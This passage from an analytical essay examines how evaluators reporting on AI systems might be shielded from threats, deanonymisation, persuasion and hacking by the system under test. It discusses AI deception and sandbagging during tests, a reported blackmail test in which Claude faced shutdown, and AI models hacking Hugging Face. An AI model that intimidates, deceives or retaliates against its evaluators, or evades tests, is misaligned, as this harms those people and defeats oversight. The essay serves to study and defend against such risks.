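A file due for release on 1 June needs to stay secret only until then, but the names of employees who helped the evaluator may need protection for decades. The US National Security Agency said in its advisory of 2 December that attackers were already copying encrypted material in the hope of reading it later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*. CIRG encourages combining methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, but it is safer still to leave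 the names out.

### Recognising an anonymous verifier

Hiding the evaluator's name works only if the system can't connect her with what she has written. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can identify people who write under pseudonyms. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of each person's posts and let it search the web.

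The agent correctly named 226 people (67% of the total), got 25 wrong and declined to answer for almost all the others. When it did name someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. Language models summarised what each person had written, and a search picked the 100 most similar accounts. Other models then chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. When the researchers kept only the most confident answers, so that 99% of those kept were correct, the method still found 45.1% of the owners. An older method, which compared features such as cities and employers, found 0.1%.

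This difference strongly affects how severe a threat must be to silence someone. Suppose the evaluator would lose 30 by keeping quiet, and the system threatens to hurt whoever publishes the finding anonymously. If the system has a chance *r* of identifying her, it has to threaten a harm of 30/*r*.

| How the system looks for her | Chance of finding her | Threat needed |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 30,000 |
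| Similarity search alone | 4.4% | about 680 |
| Search followed by reasoning | 45.1% | about 67 |

A careful evaluator would probably be harder to identify than these people, who had openly linked their accounts and had often written a lot. In a separate test on film discussions, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people who had mentioned one film in both sets of posts, and 48.1% for those who had mentioned at least ten. An evaluator who ticks boxes on a form therefore reveals much less about their identity than one who writes four pages.

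But Lermen and colleagues also identified nine of 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed, though they had to judge these matches by hand. The list of suspects may also be much shorter for an evaluator. Cutting the pool of accounts from 89,000 to 1,000 raised recall from 55% to 68%, and an AI company might know the names of all 20 people who had tested its system. However, those 20 would write about similar things, so they would be harder to tell apart by subject.

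She could ask a language model to rewrite her report, but Lermen and colleagues caution that this still leaves clues in the meaning. They also doubt that AI companies can block such searches, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or ranking.

### Watching the verifier

Random audits hide a report only from someone who has no other way of learning about it. Richter and Kusner warn that their guarantee doesn't cover leaked access logs, narrow audits or clues from elsewhere. An AI system that runs on a company's own computers may be able to read those logs. If it can see that an employee opened the test results at 11 p.m. and wrote to the regulator 20 minutes later, it doesn't need to analyse the audits to detect the report.

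A voter who gives a coercer a fake credential needs some time when he isn't watching. Finogina and colleagues think they can prove that no online voting system can protect her from a coercer who talks to her while she votes, if the system also lets her check that her device recorded her choice correctly. He can tell her to pass on everything the device shows her and make the same check himself. If she had a way to fool him, a corrupt device could use it to fool her. A human coercer can do this to only a few voters at a time, but an AI system might be able to talk to thousands at once.

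Capability may also make retaliation cheaper. The agent that attacked the matplotlib reviewer needed little computing time to write its post. In the earlier example based on Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, the agency followed up half of adverse reports and enough clean ones to make silencing the inspector unprofitable. The share of clean reports it has to investigate depends on what it costs the audited party to do her a harm of *r*:

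| Cost of retaliation | Highest safe ratio of the two investigation rates | Share of clean reports the agency has to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| 20*r* | 9.69 | 5.2% |
| 2*r* | 2.27 | 22% |
| 0.2*r* | 1.29 | 39% |
| Nothing | 1 | 50% |

If the inspected party loses nothing by retaliating, the agency has to investigate clean and adverse reports equally often, so there is no point in asking the inspector. Deniable reports therefore protect an evaluator best when the system can't easily hurt her. A system without internet access may have no way to retaliate, however capable it is.

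### People and machines that hold the evidence

Secret sharing prevents the system from working out the key, but doesn't prevent it from approaching the people who hold the shares. Copies abroad helped the Guardian because British officials had less power there, but an AI system that works over the internet can contact people in New York as easily as people in London. The evaluator therefore has to consider how exposed each holder is online as well as where they live.

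Many shares will also be on computers. When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it reported that the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. In July 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though OpenAI had not intended it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The hack shows that AI systems can break into other organisations' computers, although the target was not a verifier.

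If each of five computers has an independent 10% chance of a break-in, the chance that a system gets into at least three is under 1%. If all five run the same software and one flaw opens them all, the chance is 10%. In a 3-of-5 scheme, where any three shares unlock the file, the system could then read the file or destroy enough shares to lock it permanently. Printing the shares and putting them in safes would protect them from hackers, but the system could still phone the holders and threaten them.

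### Getting there first

A system that can read its developer's calendar may know about a test weeks ahead, so it could approach the evaluator before she has a finding to lock.

An evaluator also has to prepare any secret distress signal in advance. Loki, an online voting system published in 2024, was meant to protect voters from last-minute coercion. In *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*, Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) found weaknesses in Loki and argue that protection against last-minute coercion requires secrets agreed beforehand. The agency could therefore give every evaluator a code word for distress on her first day, before she meets the system.

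A capable system might also make its threats more credible by automating the punishment with a program, like the tools Finogina and colleagues describe for enforcing a coercer's orders. This would not help the system against an evaluator who has already locked her finding. Great capability can also weaken a threat, because an evaluator may doubt that a system that can find her anywhere will leave her alone if she obeys.

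The system could also try to change her mind without a bribe or a threat. If it convinces her that publishing the result would help criminals, she may keep quiet in good conscience. She can't dismiss that argument outright, because Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their cryptographic methods for much the same reason. Locking the finding before she discusses it with the system protects her from persuasion too, but it also stops her from holding back a result that really is dangerous. Sending the finding only to the agency reduces that risk.

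### When the verifier has found nothing

All these defences protect a finding that the evaluator has already made. If the system behaves well throughout the test and hides what it can do, she honestly files a clean report. She has no finding to lock or put in escrow, and the system has no reason to threaten her.

Suppose threats would silence half of the evaluators who find a problem, and perfect defences would let them all report. If evaluators find 90% of problems, the defences raise the share reported to the agency from 45% to 90%. If the system hides its problems so well that evaluators find only 5%, the share rises from 2.5% to 5%. The defences double the number of reports in both cases, but in the second the agency still misses 95% of the problems.

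Better defences against threats may give a system more reason to deceive. But deception can fail. If an evaluator finds a suspicious log that the system overlooked, the system then has to persuade, bribe or threaten her. The defences therefore still matter, but an agency can't conclude from a lack of threats that its evaluators are seeing everything.

### Evidence that anyone can recheck

If anyone can recheck a finding, the system gains little by threatening the person who made it. For example, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI published its disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, along with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The program that checks the proof is far less capable than the model that found it, but it only has to check whether each step follows from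 earlier ones. A system can't threaten or persuade the program, and anyone who suspects one copy has been tampered with can run another.

People still have to check what a formal proof proves. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, a July 2026 post on a cryptography blog, cautions that a Lean proof depends heavily on how its author worded the theorem, which experts often have to check. The post contrasts this with the HAWK attack, where anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages. A dishonest system could word a theorem so that it proves something subtly different from what it appears to prove. But the statement of a theorem is usually much shorter than its proof, and hundreds of people can read it, so threatening one expert would achieve little.

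Publishing a result also keeps its author from choosing the reviewers. OpenAI arranged for selected experts to review its results in computer science and physics. Its mathematical advisory panel recommended against giving chosen people early access, partly because it could bias the selection. A reviewer who hopes to be invited again has a reason not to be critical, as does an auditor who hopes to be rehired.

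Few findings about AI systems are theorems. No known proof can show whether a system will deceive its users next year. Other evaluators can repeat a test, but only while the developer gives them access to the model, and the model's answers may vary. Even mathematical findings can be hard to test. An engineer quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* points out that the quantum computers needed to run such attacks on encryption don't exist yet.

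Publishing a finding can also do harm. If Anthropic and OpenAI published their methods, anyone could test the weaknesses they announced in December, but criminals could use the methods too. While the methods stay secret, the public has to rely on the few people who have seen them, which makes those people targets for threats.

### Help for the verifier

An evaluator can use AI too. CIRG used AI models to improve Anthropic's lattice attack and estimate its cost, so the panel didn't have to judge the result unaided. An August 2026 letter on cyber defence argued that AI was "already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in saying this because they sell AI models, but CIRG's use of AI is an independent example.

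An AI verifier has no family or property to threaten, but a more capable system might still deceive or persuade it. If the verifier is a copy of the system it is checking, it may also share that system's faults. Using models from several developers would reduce this risk, as long as they don't all miss the same things.

The system's operators can also deter threats by withdrawing the system if it makes one. In the earlier example, where the audited party lost 10 if a threat failed, threats stopped being worthwhile once the chance of failure passed 86%. If the system instead lost 600 because a failed threat led to its withdrawal, that threshold would fall to about 9%. Operators do sometimes hold systems back. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to limit Astra's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first.

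Withdrawal deters threats only if the system can expect to stay in use otherwise. In the blackmail test, Claude was about to be shut down anyway, so it had little to lose. If the evaluator's report would itself lead to withdrawal, the operators need some further penalty for threatening the evaluator, or a milder response to a system that admits its faults. They also have to notice the threat in time, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack.

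The operators may also be reluctant to act. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and withdrawing a leading model then could be costly. An evaluator might have to resist pressure from the company as well as from the system, so the power to order a withdrawal is safer with the agency.

### What each defence assumes

| Defence | What it assumes | What greater capability does |
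|---|---|---|
| Locked finding | The evaluator locks it before the system approaches her, and nobody can undo the lock | The system may approach her earlier or hack the lock |
| Hidden identity | The system can't connect her with her writing or actions | Language models have made this much cheaper |
| Secret vote or fake credential | Nobody watches her all the time | The system might accompany thousands of voters at once |
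| Random investigations | The system has no other clues, and retaliation is expensive | The limit on what audits reveal still holds, but logs may expose her and retaliation may cost less |
| Escrow agent | The system can't reach or sway the agent | The agent becomes easier to find, hack or persuade |
| Dead-man's switch | Only the evaluator can send the signal | The system may forge it |
| Encryption or time lock | Nobody knows a fast way to break it | The system may read the file early, but can't destroy other people's copies |
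| Secret sharing | The numbers are random, and enough holders resist | The mathematics still holds, but the holders and their computers remain exposed |
| Evidence that anyone can recheck | Many people have access, and they check the right claim | A checked proof stays valid, but few findings about AI behaviour have one |
| All of the above | The evaluator has found the problem | The system may deceive her, leaving nothing to protect |
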